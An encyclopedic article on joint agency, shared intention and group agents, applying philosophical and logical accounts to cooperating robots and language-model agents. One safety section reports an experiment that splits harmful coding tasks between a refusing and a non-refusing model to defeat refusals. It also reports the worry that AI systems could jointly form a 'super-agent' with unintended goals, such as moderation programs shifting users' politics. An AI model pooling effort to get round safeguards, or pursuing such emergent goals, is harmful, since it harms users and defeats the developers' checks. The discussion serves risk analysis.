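# Joint agency and collective intention in multi-agent AI systems

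## What it means for several agents to act as one

Joint agency is the capacity of several agents to act together towards a shared goal while each remains an agent in its own right. A group agent is a group that is itself an agent, with its own goals and choices, as many people think companies and states are. Both notions come from the philosophy of action and are now also used in logic, robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) research, where programs that plan and act for themselves now often work in groups. "Collective intention" covers both the intentions that members of a group share and those that the group itself holds.

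### Three ways to carry a crate

A crate too heavy for either of two warehouse robots to move alone stands at the foot of a ramp. A few minutes later, it is at the top. Someone who watched only the crate could not tell which of three things had happened.

Two robots may push a crate in the same direction without acting together. One might have orders to clear the foot of a ramp and the other to bring crates to the loading dock, with neither having any information about the other's task. They are then a mere collection of two agents whose separate efforts add up. If one drives off halfway, the other will not try to bring it back.

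In one example of joint agency, two robots each have the goal that they get a crate to the top together, and each expects the other to do its part. When one robot's wheels slip, its partner holds the weight and waits.

The two robots may instead be best described as a single carrier, which makes the pair a group agent. They pooled their camera readings into one estimate of where the crate was, and a procedure running across both machines chose one route. Asking what the pair is trying to do is a better way to predict what happens when a pallet blocks the ramp than studying either robot alone.

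*Occlusion-Based Object Transportation Around Obstacles With a Swarm of Miniature Robots* (Queiroz and MacRae, 2026) simulates small robots that push an object to a goal using cameras but no means of communication. Each follows a rule that Chen and colleagues devised in the 2010s. A robot that reaches the object looks for the goal. If it can see the goal, it is on the wrong side and moves round; if the object hides the goal, it pushes. Chen and colleagues proved that the object eventually arrives, provided that nothing else blocks the view and the robots keep redistributing themselves along the side where the goal is hidden. To handle obstacles, Queiroz and MacRae let a robot that loses sight of the goal stop and serve as an intermediate goal for the rest, so that a chain of robots can lead the object round a wall. The robots detect one another as bodies that take up room along the object's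 edge, but they have no representation of what the others are trying to do.

*Multi-Robot Box Transport over Different Surfaces with Decentralized Role-based Proportional Control* (Bhatt, Yarragangu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that more closely matches the crate on the ramp. Each robot uses its own position and heading and those of the box to choose one of three roles: pushing the box, resisting it so that it does not gather too much speed, or supporting it so that it does not slip out of the formation. Six simulated robots moved boxes over flat, uphill and downhill ground with a higher success rate than a standard method in which the robots follow a virtual leader, and four real robots moved a 1.2-kilogram box. The roles complement each other as they would in a good team, but this coordination comes from rules that the designers wrote, and the only message a robot receives from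 its partners is a request to stop. Whether this is joint agency depends on whether sharing a goal requires more than each robot storing the same destination.

In *PAINT* (Cao, An and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot responds to the intent of its partner, which may be a person or another robot. The robot uses the recent positions and speeds of its own arm joints to estimate the force and twist that the partner is applying to the load, and it moves accordingly. "Intent" here means a push in some direction, which is far less than philosophers mean by the word. The arrangement is also one-sided, because the leading partner needs no model of the robot that follows.

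*ACLM* (2026) presents a method for robots that carry a load together. It starts with a single optimisation problem that covers the load and all the robots, with one objective to minimise over the planned movement. The group is therefore modelled as one decision-maker. The method then divides the computation among the robots, so the number of machines doing the computing does not determine the number of agents. If the robots only carry out the solution, however, they are more like one agent with several bodies than a group agent in the full sense, whose members are agents themselves.

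### Each without the next

Each of these cases can occur without the next, and a group agent may not even need the case before it.

John Searle used an example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, to distinguish acting together from merely acting at the same time. People sitting in a park all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. They avoid bumping into one another, but they are not doing anything together. If a dance troupe made the same movements as part of a piece, the dancers would be acting together. Searle concluded that the difference lies in what the participants intend.

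Joint agency can likewise occur without a group agent. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the examples of workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. They may share intentions and gain from cooperating, but the agents are still the individuals. List reserves group agency for organised bodies, such as firms and states, whose behaviour we can explain well only by ascribing beliefs and goals to the whole. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) similarly requires more than joint action by the members. A group agent must also be able to pursue its goals flexibly across varied situations and to make and honour commitments. Two robots that cooperate on one crate and then separate have not shown that they can do either.

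Conversely, a larger agent can have an aim that its members do not share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a graduate student in physics whose funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race. The student works on rockets, thinks about a career and a mortgage, and does not care about the race. If the country is an agent, it has an aim that the student lacks. In the crate example, each robot might likewise only keep its own corner level, while the procedure that connects the robots steers the crate to the dock.

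### The basic terms

List sets three conditions for agency: an agent has states that represent how things are, has states that represent how it would like them to be, and can act on its surroundings based on both. A robot with a map, a destination and a motor meets these conditions. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, instead treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robotic vacuum cleaner both rank low on these dimensions, but they differ in kind from a grain of sand drifting in a current. Chai and Railton note that an organised group may both consist of agents and be capable of agency itself.

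Acting as one does not require a human mind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that a robot may cross a room and carry out complex tasks without having human-like beliefs. In this literature, "belief" and "goal" usually refer to the role an internal state plays in producing behaviour, whether or not the machine experiences anything.

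A goal is a state of affairs that an agent steers towards, changing its means if circumstances change. An intention is a goal or course of action that the agent has settled on and now plans around. A robot whose goal is to reach the top of a ramp may still be choosing between two lanes. Once it intends to take the left lane, it stops comparing them and works out where to brake.

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants or will do. The robot in *PAINT* has at most a little of this ability, in that it estimates which way its partner is pushing. A robot with more of it would, for example, expect its partner to take a wrong turn because the partner's map is out of date.

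Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a demanding condition. Suppose two robots must lift a crate at the same moment or it will tip. One sends a radio message, "lift at noon", over a channel that sometimes fails. The other receives it, but the sender cannot be sure of that. If the receiver sends a confirmation, it cannot be sure that the confirmation arrived, and each further message leaves its own sender with the same doubt. A clock that both robots can see solves the problem if each can also see the other looking at it.

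Many recent studies concern language-model agents. These are programs in which a large language model, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, repeatedly chooses actions, uses tools such as a web browser, and observes the results. The usual vocabulary does not clearly separate one agent from several. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven definitions, and the one by Masterman and colleagues says that the architecture of an AI agent may contain a single agent or many working on the same problem.

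### Acting as one and performing well

Collective agency, in the sense of acting as one, is easy to confuse with collective intelligence, which concerns how well a group performs. *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of large societies of AI agents, defines collective intelligence by a comparison:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is what agent i produces alone on a task x, I is how the agents interact, and g is what the group produces. The group is collectively intelligent if it produces a better result than its best member working alone. Adding members does not guarantee this, since agents that never read one another's output are equivalent to the same number of agents working separately.

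Even the two robots on separate errands do well by this measure. Together they moved a crate that neither could have moved alone, and they interacted only through the crate. But the pair has no goal. A group agent, meanwhile, may perform badly. A carrier that averages a good camera with a faulty one acts as a unit but steers worse than the half with the good camera would on its own. *Superminds Test* also stipulates that the group has no predefined hierarchy or protocol, which would exclude most companies, the standard examples of group agents.

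The two properties may still have common causes. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that the performance of coordinated AI systems may grow with the number of agents and the density of their interaction, given enough computing power. It also suggests that specialisation may make AI more efficient, and that group agency may easily emerge from the coordination specialists need, as in a fully automated corporation. The step from coordination to group agency is weak, because List's strikers coordinate without forming a group agent. Something besides coordination has to account for the corporation's goals.

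### The unintended super-agent

AI safety researchers care about the distinction because a group agent might form without anyone wanting it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) describes the worry that several simpler AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" whose capabilities and goals differ from those of every member. If that can happen, a developer cannot show that the combination is harmless by testing each system separately.

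*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) splits the worry about agents acting as one into capabilities and goals. A termite colony has the capability to build a mound, which no single termite has. It would also be odd to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but ascribing that goal to the colony lets us predict much of its behavior.

There is experimental evidence that combining models can increase their capabilities. Hammond and colleagues report work by Jones and colleagues, who split harmful programming tasks between a strong model that refuses dangerous requests and a weaker one that does not. Individual models produced the intended vulnerable code less than 3 percent of the time, while the combination produced it 43 percent of the time. This shows that models that are safe individually can be unsafe together. But the people who divided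 up the work supplied the aim, so the experiment leaves open whether a group of models can acquire an aim of its own.

Hammond and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a group with a goal that none of its members was given. Each moderation program on a large social network has the task of raising engagement or filtering out unwanted content, but together the programs steadily shift users' political views in one direction. An observer might then predict their joint behaviour best by supposing that the shift is the group's goal. Hammond and colleagues call such discussion speculative. In early 2025 they knew of no collective agency among advanced AI agents, only of simpler cases such as a swarm of termite-inspired robots that build large structures without central coordination.

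Whether several agents act as one also matters in practice for deciding who is responsible for harm. Suppose the crate slides back down the ramp and injures someone. If the robots were doing separate tasks, an investigator can examine what each did and who set its task. If they were partners, the investigator can understand what each did only by knowing what it expected of the other. If the pair was a group agent, the decision that caused the injury may belong to neither robot, and List argues that a group agent's actions are not automatically its members' actions. There may then be a responsibility gap, in which no person or body meets the usual conditions for being responsible for the harm. Hammond and colleagues add that the law is already unsettled for a single AI agent, since perhaps neither the developer nor the user is liable for harm that neither could reasonably have expected.

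### Where the definitions disagree

Definitions of joint action differ on whether the members must represent the group. Searle requires each participant to have a thought of the form "we are doing this", and the philosopher Michael Bratman requires each to intend that they do it together. The robots that push whenever the crate hides the goal have neither, so on these views they do not act together, however reliably they deliver the crate. Other definitions do not require any member to have a notion of a "we". Some of these rely on a statistical boundary around the group, called a Markov blanket.

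Philosophers disagree about whether the members must be committed to one another. Margaret Gilbert holds that partners in a joint activity owe it to each other to do their parts and may not simply withdraw, so a robot whose battery ran low on the ramp would wrong its partner if it put down its end without warning. Bratman holds that such obligations usually accompany shared intentions but are not essential to them. *Five elements of group agency* instead requires that members intentionally go along with the guidance of a spokesperson or of a voice that the group constructs. That requirement would exclude the unintended super-agent by definition, but the moderation programs would be no less harmful.

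Jørgensen and colleagues hold that a group is an agent if treating it as one predicts what it does. They make this view exact using causal abstraction, a way of checking whether a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. For List, successful prediction is good evidence of agency, but an agent must actually have representations, goals and the capacity to act on them. The two views differ on the crate-pushing swarm. "It wants the crate at the goal" predicts the swarm's behaviour well, even when a wall is in the way, but it is hard to point to anything in the swarm as a whole, beyond the individual robots, that represents where the crate is or where it should go.

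## Philosophical accounts of shared intention and group agents

If two robots intend to get a crate up a ramp together, something about that intention has to be collective. *Joint Guidance*, a paper on how partners keep a joint action under control, distinguishes three places where philosophers have looked for the collective element: the intention's content, its mode and its subject. Bratman puts it in the content, so each partner intends that both of them do something. Searle puts it in the mode, as a special way of intending. Gilbert puts it in the subject, so the intention belongs to the pair. The choice matters for artificial agents because it determines what to look for in them. A program can easily store a plan for "us", but it is much harder to say what would make one program obligated to help another.

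### Searle's primitive "we"

In *Collective Intentions and Actions*, an essay first published in 1990, Searle (2010) holds that intentions of the form "we intend to do such-and-such" are primitive, meaning that they cannot be reduced to any set of intentions of the form "I intend".

Searle was arguing against an analysis by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller. On their account, a member of a group has a we-intention to do X if the member intends to do their part in X, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this. In Searle's counterexample, as recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the graduates of a business school have all learned from Adam Smith that selfish conduct helps humanity through an invisible hand. Each sets out to get rich and thereby do their part in helping humanity, and believes that the others think the same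 way. They seem to meet all the conditions, yet they are not cooperating. Requiring each to intend to do their part "in our joint action" would make the analysis circular, because joint action is what the analysis is meant to explain.

Searle places the we-intention inside individual minds and allows no group mind over and above them. *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* (Ludwig, 2007) reconstructs the account from an example in which Jones stirs a hollandaise sauce while Smith pours in the ingredients. Jones's intention has the form "achieve collective B by means of singular A", where B is the mixing of the sauce and A is Jones's stirring. Smith's intention has the same B, but A is Smith's pouring. Searle also holds that what someone intends cannot depend on whether they are right about their surroundings, so Jones could have the same we-intention even if Smith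 were a hallucination.

Ludwig uses this independence from the facts to construct a counterexample to Searle's account. Three inmates of three distant institutions each dream that an angel has recruited them, along with partners they will never meet, to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge. One is to mine the north tower, another the south tower and the third the middle of the span. All three escape, happen to plant their explosives on the same day, and set them off at about five in the afternoon. Each has an intention of Searle's form, and their combined actions destroy the bridge, but they do not intentionally destroy it together. They have no connection with one another, and Searle's account describes only what goes on within each of them.

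Ludwig's own proposal is that "we moved the crate" is ambiguous. It can mean that each of us moved it, or that there was a single event, a moving of the crate, of which each of us and nobody else was an agent:

∃e (e is a moving of the crate, each of us is an agent of e, and no one else is)

This second reading requires neither a group agent nor a special mode of intending. Even the two robots on unrelated errands moved the crate together in this thin sense, although they did not intend to.

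For Searle, a language-model agent that writes "we are updating the database" does not thereby show that it has a we-intention. According to Ludwig, Searle accepts a form of the principle that a state is mental only if it is conscious or disposes its owner to have conscious states. An artificial agent would therefore need a mind capable of consciousness, and an internal state that only functioned like a we-intention would not be enough. Searle's account does not, however, require the agent to be capable of having obligations to its partners.

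### Bratman's interlocking plans

Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, starts with a single person making plans. Someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston next month has to find a ticket, can rule out flying to Paris, and may leave it until later to decide how to get from the airport to the house. Norms of rationality govern such partial plans: the planner should fill in the means in time, keep different plans consistent, and not reopen a settled question without new information. Bratman's conjecture is that this capacity, with a few additions, is enough for acting together. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if:

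1. each intends that they travel there together;
2. each intends that this happen partly by way of the other's intention;
3. each intends that it happen through subplans that mesh, and through responsiveness to each other;
4. each person's intention will persist, other things equal, if and only if the other's does;
5. all this is largely out in the open between them.

"Together" in the first condition does not imply cooperation, so two strangers on the same plane count as travelling together. The second condition excludes a traveller who intends to take the other to Boston in the boot of a car. Subplans mesh if both can be carried out. If two people each intend that they paint the house, but one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple all over, their subplans do not mesh. Their reasons for painting it, however, can be entirely different.

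Cooperation then follows from the ordinary norms of planning. If I intend that we fly together and I know that you cannot manage your luggage, your getting on the plane is a means to what I intend, so leaving you to struggle would be irrational by the same standard that applies to my own plans.

The fourth condition addresses a problem that the philosopher David Velleman raised. To intend something is to settle that it will happen, but neither of us alone can settle what we both do. Bratman replies that if your intention will last as long as mine does, I can be confident that my intending our trip will lead us to take it, and you can be confident of the same about your intention.

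Critics have argued that Bratman's conditions are too easy to meet. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) describes two people who happen to meet at a bank, each pursuing a separate strategic gain, and who might satisfy the conditions without any real collective agency. The example is a good objection to the first condition alone. But the two would also have to intend that their plans mesh, respond to each other's efforts, and each keep their intention only as long as the other did. If they met all of these conditions, it would be less obvious that they were acting separately.

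Bratman claims only that the conditions are sufficient, so the crate-pushing swarm may still act together in some way that the theory does not cover. For agents that might meet the conditions, the question can largely be settled by looking at how their internal states function. Bratman allows the more complex contents to be tacit, as dispositions to track and respond to a partner's intentions, and accepts that other psychological mechanisms could serve the same function. Two language-model agents writing a program together could qualify if each represented the other's plan, changed its own to avoid conflicts, helped when the other was stuck and stopped when the other gave up. These plans and representations would have to guide what the agents do, so an agent that wrote a cooperative plan and then ignored it would not qualify.

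Bratman argues that people can share an intention without having obligations to one another. He imagines a string quartet whose members have been reading Ayn Rand, the novelist who celebrated self-interest, and insist that they have no such obligations. They can still play the piece by adjusting to one another's parts. The norms that matter are those of consistency and of taking the means to one's ends, and they apply to each player individually.

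### Gilbert's joint commitment

Gilbert (2022) argues in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* that the quartet leaves out the main feature of acting together. If Marta and José are walking to the bank together and José suddenly stops, Marta has the standing to demand that he go on and to rebuke him for stopping, which a bystander does not obviously have. If José announces "I'm going back home", Marta may feel that he should have asked first. This changes if they understood from the start that either could leave at any time.

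Gilbert explains acting together in terms of joint commitment. Two people have a collective goal if they are jointly committed to endorse it "as a body", which means that their actions are together to emulate those of a single endorser of the goal. They act together if each acts in light of that commitment to promote the goal. In the basic case, a joint commitment forms when each person openly expresses readiness for it and this is common knowledge. Normally neither can cancel it alone. Because each helped to make the commitment, each can call the other to order for breaking it.

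These obligations are not moral ones. In an example from Bratman, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pillager and a lazy plunderer raid a village together. Bratman argues that the pillager has no right to complain that the plunderer is slacking, and that shared activity can therefore exist without obligations. Gilbert answers that the pillager does have the standing to complain, although it would be wrong to use it.

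A harder case for Gilbert is one in which Marta and José agree to walk to the bank while each secretly plans to prevent it, Marta by starting a quarrel halfway and José by complaining of a bad knee. Gilbert accepts that getting to the bank is still their collective goal. *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment* also points out that, on her theory, a joint commitment to do something can exist although no member personally intends to act to bring it about. Bratman objects that an intention is supposed to explain coordinated action, and that what Marta and José actually intend explains why the walk will break down. They may well owe each other something, but it seems odd to say that they share an intention to reach the bank.

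Gilbert's counterargument is that joint commitments make shared action more stable. She describes a buyer who is choosing between two designs of manufactured creatures to carry a heavy table up the steps to her house. Creatures built to Bratman's specification can change their minds halfway up and leave. The buyer chooses those built to Gilbert's, because they understand that they cannot cancel the commitment alone and that the others may rebuke them if they try. This is a good reason to want joint commitments in a team, but it does not show that acting together requires them.

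To meet Gilbert's condition, an artificial agent would need to express readiness to commit jointly with its partners, share common knowledge of that readiness with them, and be answerable to them afterwards. Engineers can build much of the corresponding behaviour. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) uses philosophical accounts of commitment to work out what a robot that guides people would need, including the ability to monitor its partner and signal proactively. The logical theory of joint persistent goals similarly requires a team member to tell the others when it finds that the goal is settled. But Gilbert's condition is normative. A robot that never leaves a joint activity without permission behaves as if it owed its partner something, but it might do so only because its designer made leaving impossible.

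### Tuomela's we-mode

Tuomela later moved away from the analysis that Searle criticised and towards Searle's own position. His later theory distinguishes cooperation in the "I-mode" from cooperation in the "we-mode". Neighbours who clear litter from a beach because each wants a clean place to swim are cooperating in the I-mode, and each may stop when it no longer benefits them. In the we-mode, they act as members of a group. Tuomela gives three criteria for this mode: the members act for a reason that belongs to the group, the goal is satisfied for one of them only if it is satisfied for all, and they are collectively committed to the goal.

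The requirement of a shared reason seems too strong for joint action in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes politicians from rival parties who work together to pass a law although each finds the other's motives unacceptable. Tuomela could say that they are cooperating in the I-mode, but then plenty of ordinary joint action falls outside the we-mode. He could instead say that their common reason is that passing laws is a parliament's job, but that makes a group reason very easy to find.

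Part of the we-mode is easy to build. When engineers train several programs on one shared team score, the goal is by construction satisfied for all members or for none. A group reason is more demanding because it would have to affect what an agent does when the group's goal conflicts with its own assignment. For example, a testing agent might put aside its quota to fix a fault that is holding up the team. A functional reading could cover this behavior too. Collective commitment raises the same question as Gilbert's theory, namely whether a stable disposition to stay with the group is enough or whether the members must also be answerable to it.

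### Less demanding proposals

Bratman's conditions require intentions about other people's intentions. Small children appear to play together before they can reason about such intentions, and most robots never reason this way, so several philosophers have looked for simpler accounts.

Elisabeth Pacherie calls one such proposal "shared intention lite". Two people share an intention to do something if each thinks of themself as a member of a team made up of the two, believes that both do, reasons that this action would be best for the team, and therefore intends to do their part. The third condition is team reasoning, in which an agent asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what you will do?". Programming an agent to ask that question is not difficult. But the theory does not specify when an agent will think of itself as part of a team, and an AI system may do so simply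 because a designer's instructions tell it to. Ludwig's three bombers also nearly meet these conditions, since each thinks of the mission as a team's, believes that the unknown partners do too, and works out a part in it.

On Stephen Butterfill's Simple View, two agents act jointly exactly when there is some type of action that each intends the two of them to perform together, and their intentions are appropriately related to what they do. An artificial agent would need to represent itself and its partner as the ones who will act, but would not need to represent the partner's intentions. Bratman's example of the traveller and the car boot tests this view. Suppose that each of two people intends that they go to Boston together and plans to lock the other in the boot. The Simple View can exclude this case only by relying on "together" or "appropriately related", neither of which is self-explanatory.

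Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, question the strategy all these theories share, which is to explain acting jointly by some special state of the agents. They start instead from collective goals. A collective goal is an outcome to which several agents' actions, taken together, are directed, whatever mechanism directs them. Of all these approaches, this one most readily allows for joint action by simple machines. It makes the crate-pushing swarm a serious candidate because its members' movements are directed at one outcome.

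*Joint Guidance* argues that joint action requires control as well as intention. It begins with two climbers, Alice and Bob, whose harnesses are linked and who plan to lean back over a cliff on the count of three. At "three", both are so frightened that they faint. Their bodies slump backwards into exactly the right position, and they descend in perfect synchrony. They intended to do this together, their intention caused it (by frightening them), and it happened as planned. But neither controlled the descent, and it is hard to call it something they did.

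According to *Joint Guidance*, an action is joint only if it comes from exercising a capacity to guide jointly. This capacity consists of task co-representation, in which each partner keeps track of the other's part of the task as well as their own, and a sense of commitment, which keeps each of them engaged until they finish or agree to stop.

The two unconscious climbers are a problem for any theory that requires a collective intention only to cause the right movements. They are less of a problem for Bratman, whose 2014 book adds a further condition. As *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* explains, the shared intention must lead to the joint activity through public mutual responsiveness that tracks the intended end. The climbers fail this condition because they are not responding to anything. *Joint Guidance* mainly adds an account of the psychological capacities that could produce this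 responsiveness.

This addition is useful to engineers because they can test for control by interfering. If one robot slows down, the other should adjust to keep the crate moving towards the top. The four-legged robot in *PAINT* already adjusts to its partner's push, though it does not represent the partner's task. Task co-representation has a clear functional interpretation, but the sense of commitment is more ambiguous. It may be only a tendency to persist when something else looks more rewarding, which a program can have, or it may be a feeling of being bound.

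### Group agents and the discursive dilemma

An intention can have two subjects, or a single subject made up of two agents. Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, compares the first possibility to siblings sharing a parent, since one intention belongs to each agent. The second requires an aggregate subject that can itself have intentions. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend aggregate subjects of this kind with an argument that starts from a problem with voting.

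Suppose that three AI agents have to decide whether to release a software update. They agree that they should release it if and only if it passes the tests and is secure. They then vote as follows:

| | Passes the tests? | Secure? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers are inconsistent. The group holds that the update passes the tests, that it is secure, that these two things are enough for release, and that the group should not release the update. This is the discursive dilemma, and it is not especially rare. Each agent can answer the two premises in four ways, which gives 64 combinations for the three agents, and six of these produce the inconsistency.

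List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. For connected propositions like these, no procedure can accept every consistent set of views from the members, weight all members equally, treat every proposition the same way, and always produce complete and consistent group judgements. A group that wants to be consistent has to give up one of the other requirements.

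One way is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. The three agents then release the update, although two of them think they should not. With three premises, the group can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three colleagues arriving in Chicago will take the train only if it is safe, quick and scenic. Each rejects a different premise, so each concludes that they should not take the train. But a majority accepts each premise, so the group takes it.

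List and Pettit therefore infer that a group's attitudes are not a simple function of its members' attitudes. If agents B and C had rejected both premises, the individual views on release would be the same as in the table, one in favour and two against, but the premise-based procedure would decide against release. So the group's view on a question depends on what its members think about several propositions at once, and their views on that question alone do not determine it.

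Pettit then argues that such a group can have a mind of its own. It has the functional marks of an agent, since its earlier judgements constrain its later ones, it generally revises its judgements in response to evidence, and it acts on them in pursuit of its goals. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* summarises List and Pettit's requirements as theoretical rationality in forming and revising representations and practical rationality in acting on them.

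One objection is that the members may be keeping the group consistent themselves. If each colleague intends the group to stay consistent, those intentions explain its consistency without a group mind. The objection has less force against artificial groups, in which a script may collect the votes and derive the conclusion while no member has any attitude towards the group's consistency. But then the standard for having a group mind seems too easy to meet, since a few lines of code can count votes on two premises and combine the results. Such a script solves the dilemma, but it does not show that the group can revise its judgements over time or pursue a goal when conditions change, which are the abilities that would make it an agent.

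These conditions do not require the members to share an intention or have obligations to one another, or the group to be conscious. A group can therefore be an agent by meeting them in a functional sense. It must meet further conditions to be held responsible for what it does, including being able to recognise and act on normative reasons.

### Can AI systems share intentions?

In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, Seumas Miller (2025) largely denies that robots can perform joint actions. On his theory, two agents perform a joint action if each intentionally does a part, on the condition that the other does theirs, to realise an end that both have, provided that they truly and mutually believe all this. The theory looks quite applicable to machines because it does not involve a group mind, a special kind of we-intention or any moral concept. Miller nonetheless uses it only as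 a model for what robots do, and does not ascribe ends or intentions to them. On his account, a robot and a person who lift a patient onto a bed together are doing something analogous to a joint action.

Miller gives two kinds of reason. The first is that it is unclear how a robot could have an irreducible we-intention, or how an entity made up of two things as different as a robot and a human could have one. This is a difficulty for Searle's and Gilbert's theories in particular. The second is that robots cannot recognise moral properties or act for moral reasons, so they cannot take part in morally significant joint actions or hold institutional roles that carry rights and duties. That would disqualify a robot from being a police officer's partner, but would hardly prevent it from helping someone with a crate. It also does not directly refute Gilbert, who explicitly holds that the obligations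 between partners are not moral. Miller deliberately considers only existing robots and describes them as doing specialised tasks in narrow domains. Language-model agents do not fit that description because they take on many kinds of task, but their versatility does not settle whether they ever act for moral reasons.

Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, argue that the word "collaboration" implies parties of similar status. Respect for human dignity and the principle of transparency may require us to distinguish sharply between real peers and fake ones, and a commercial product designed to seem like a co-worker may be a fake peer. This is a reason for caution about human-AI teams, but it is less relevant to groups made up only of AI agents, whose members may well have similar status.

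Functionalists reply to the critics that collective agency depends on what the whole can do. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* argues that it is a mistake to judge a collective by the intrinsic properties of its parts, such as whether the AI component is conscious. On this account, a human-AI system can be a collective agent if its parts have aligned goals, complement each other, and interact stably. A doctor who understands a patient's circumstances might form such a system with a program that finds patterns in thousands of scans. Several trading programs that share market data but have no unified goal would not form one.

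These criteria may be too broad, since a notebook also complements its owner and works reliably. In response, the paper distinguishes contributions that help constitute the system's thinking from those that are merely instrumental to it. It gives no way to measure this difference, so borderline cases remain difficult.

The same paper also concedes that expecting an AI system to internalise human values is like expecting a calculator to appreciate the beauty of mathematics. If that is right, the doctor and the program might form one group agent even though only the doctor has intentions in the ordinary sense. Critics who deny that the program shares the doctor's intention and functionalists who call the pair an agent could then both be correct, because the critics' claim is about joint agency and the functionalists' claim is about group agency.

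Some philosophers prefer a category between social and non-social interaction. Strasser (2024), drawing on work with Eric Schwitzgebel, calls exchanges with large language models "quasi-social", meaning that they are not fully social but that the machine partner can have features that make social reactions to it more than a metaphor. Löhr (2022) goes further in *Robot rights in joint action*, using thought experiments to argue that even robots that feel nothing can have entitlements against the people they work with.

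Löhr's claim is about what people owe to robots, whereas Gilbert's theory also requires robots to owe something in return. Part of this can be tested by how an agent responds to rebukes. An agent may change what it does next when a supervising agent tells it that it should not have abandoned a shared task, but that is not enough, since a thermostat also changes what it does when someone turns the dial. A rebuke in Gilbert's sense appeals to a commitment that the offender helped to make, and only a party to the commitment has the standing to issue it. An agent that was sensitive to this would treat a complaint from its partner differently from the same complaint by a bystander, and would stop doing so once the partner had released it from the commitment.

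## Joint intentions in logic and in planning systems

Programmers who want robots to work as a team have to decide when a robot may stop helping and what it must do first. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) answered this in formal logic in *On Acting Together*. They defined a team's intention entirely in terms of its members' beliefs and goals, much as Bratman does. But their definitions imply that no member can simply stop helping, which is closer to Gilbert's view.

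The opening example is a convoy in which A drives ahead to lead B home until B recognises the way. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that A doesn't know where B lives, A has to give up the intention to lead, and nothing in the arrangement stops A from speeding off. Mistaken beliefs can also break up the convoy. When A makes a turn, B may wrongly conclude that A is lost and make other plans. When B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. Even if A would stop, B may not know that and may be afraid to pull over.

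### From a goal to a joint intention

In the theory's notation, (BEL x p) means that x believes p, and (GOAL x p) means that x has p as a goal. (MB x y p) means that x and y mutually believe p, which is like common knowledge except that it can be mistaken. ◇p means that p is true now or will be at some point, and □¬p means that p will never be true. (UNTIL r s) means that s stays true until r becomes true.

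In the crate example, x is the robot at the front, y is the robot at the back, and p is "the crate is at the top of the ramp". The robots' reason for moving the crate is q, for example that a customer has ordered the contents. An agent's goals must be consistent with its beliefs, so a robot cannot keep a goal it believes is impossible.

A persistent goal is a goal that an agent does not drop without a good reason:

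(PGOAL x p q) = (BEL x ¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇p) ∧ (UNTIL [(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q)] (GOAL x ◇p))

A robot has a persistent goal to get a crate to the top of a ramp if it believes the crate is not there yet, wants it there, and keeps wanting this until it believes that the crate has arrived, that it never will, or that the reason for moving it no longer holds. An individual intention is a persistent goal to have done something while believing throughout that one was doing it, so a robot that knocks the crate up the ramp by accident has not carried out an intention to move it.

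Levesque and colleagues found that this definition cannot be extended to a team simply by replacing each belief with a mutual belief and each goal with a mutual goal. If the front robot alone learns that the task is impossible, it has to drop the goal, so the goal is no longer mutual. But the definition requires the mutual goal to last until the robots mutually believe that the task is over, and the rear robot has heard nothing. The definition is therefore false of any pair in which one member learns first that the task is over. Letting the commitment lapse as soon as mutual belief lapses would not help, because any doubt about a partner would then end it, as in the convoy.

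Their solution is the weak goal, which describes what team members can safely assume about one another:

(WG x y p) = [¬(BEL x p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇p)] ∨ [(BEL x p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y p))] ∨ [(BEL x □¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y □¬p))]

Either the robot still wants the crate at the top, or it believes that the crate is there and wants both robots to believe this mutually, or it believes that the crate will never get there and wants both to believe that mutually. The definition of a joint persistent goal then needs two abbreviations, one for a mutual goal (MG) and one for a weak mutual goal (WMG):

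(MG x y p) = (MB x y [(GOAL x ◇p) ∧ (GOAL y ◇p)])

(WMG x y p) = (MB x y [(WG x y p) ∧ (WG y x p)])

(JPG x y p q) = (MB x y ¬p) ∧ (MG x y p) ∧ (UNTIL [(MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p) ∨ (MB x y ¬q)] (WMG x y p))

The robots mutually believe that the crate is not yet at the top and that both want it there. Until they mutually believe that it has arrived, that it never will, or that the reason for moving it no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has at least the weak goal.

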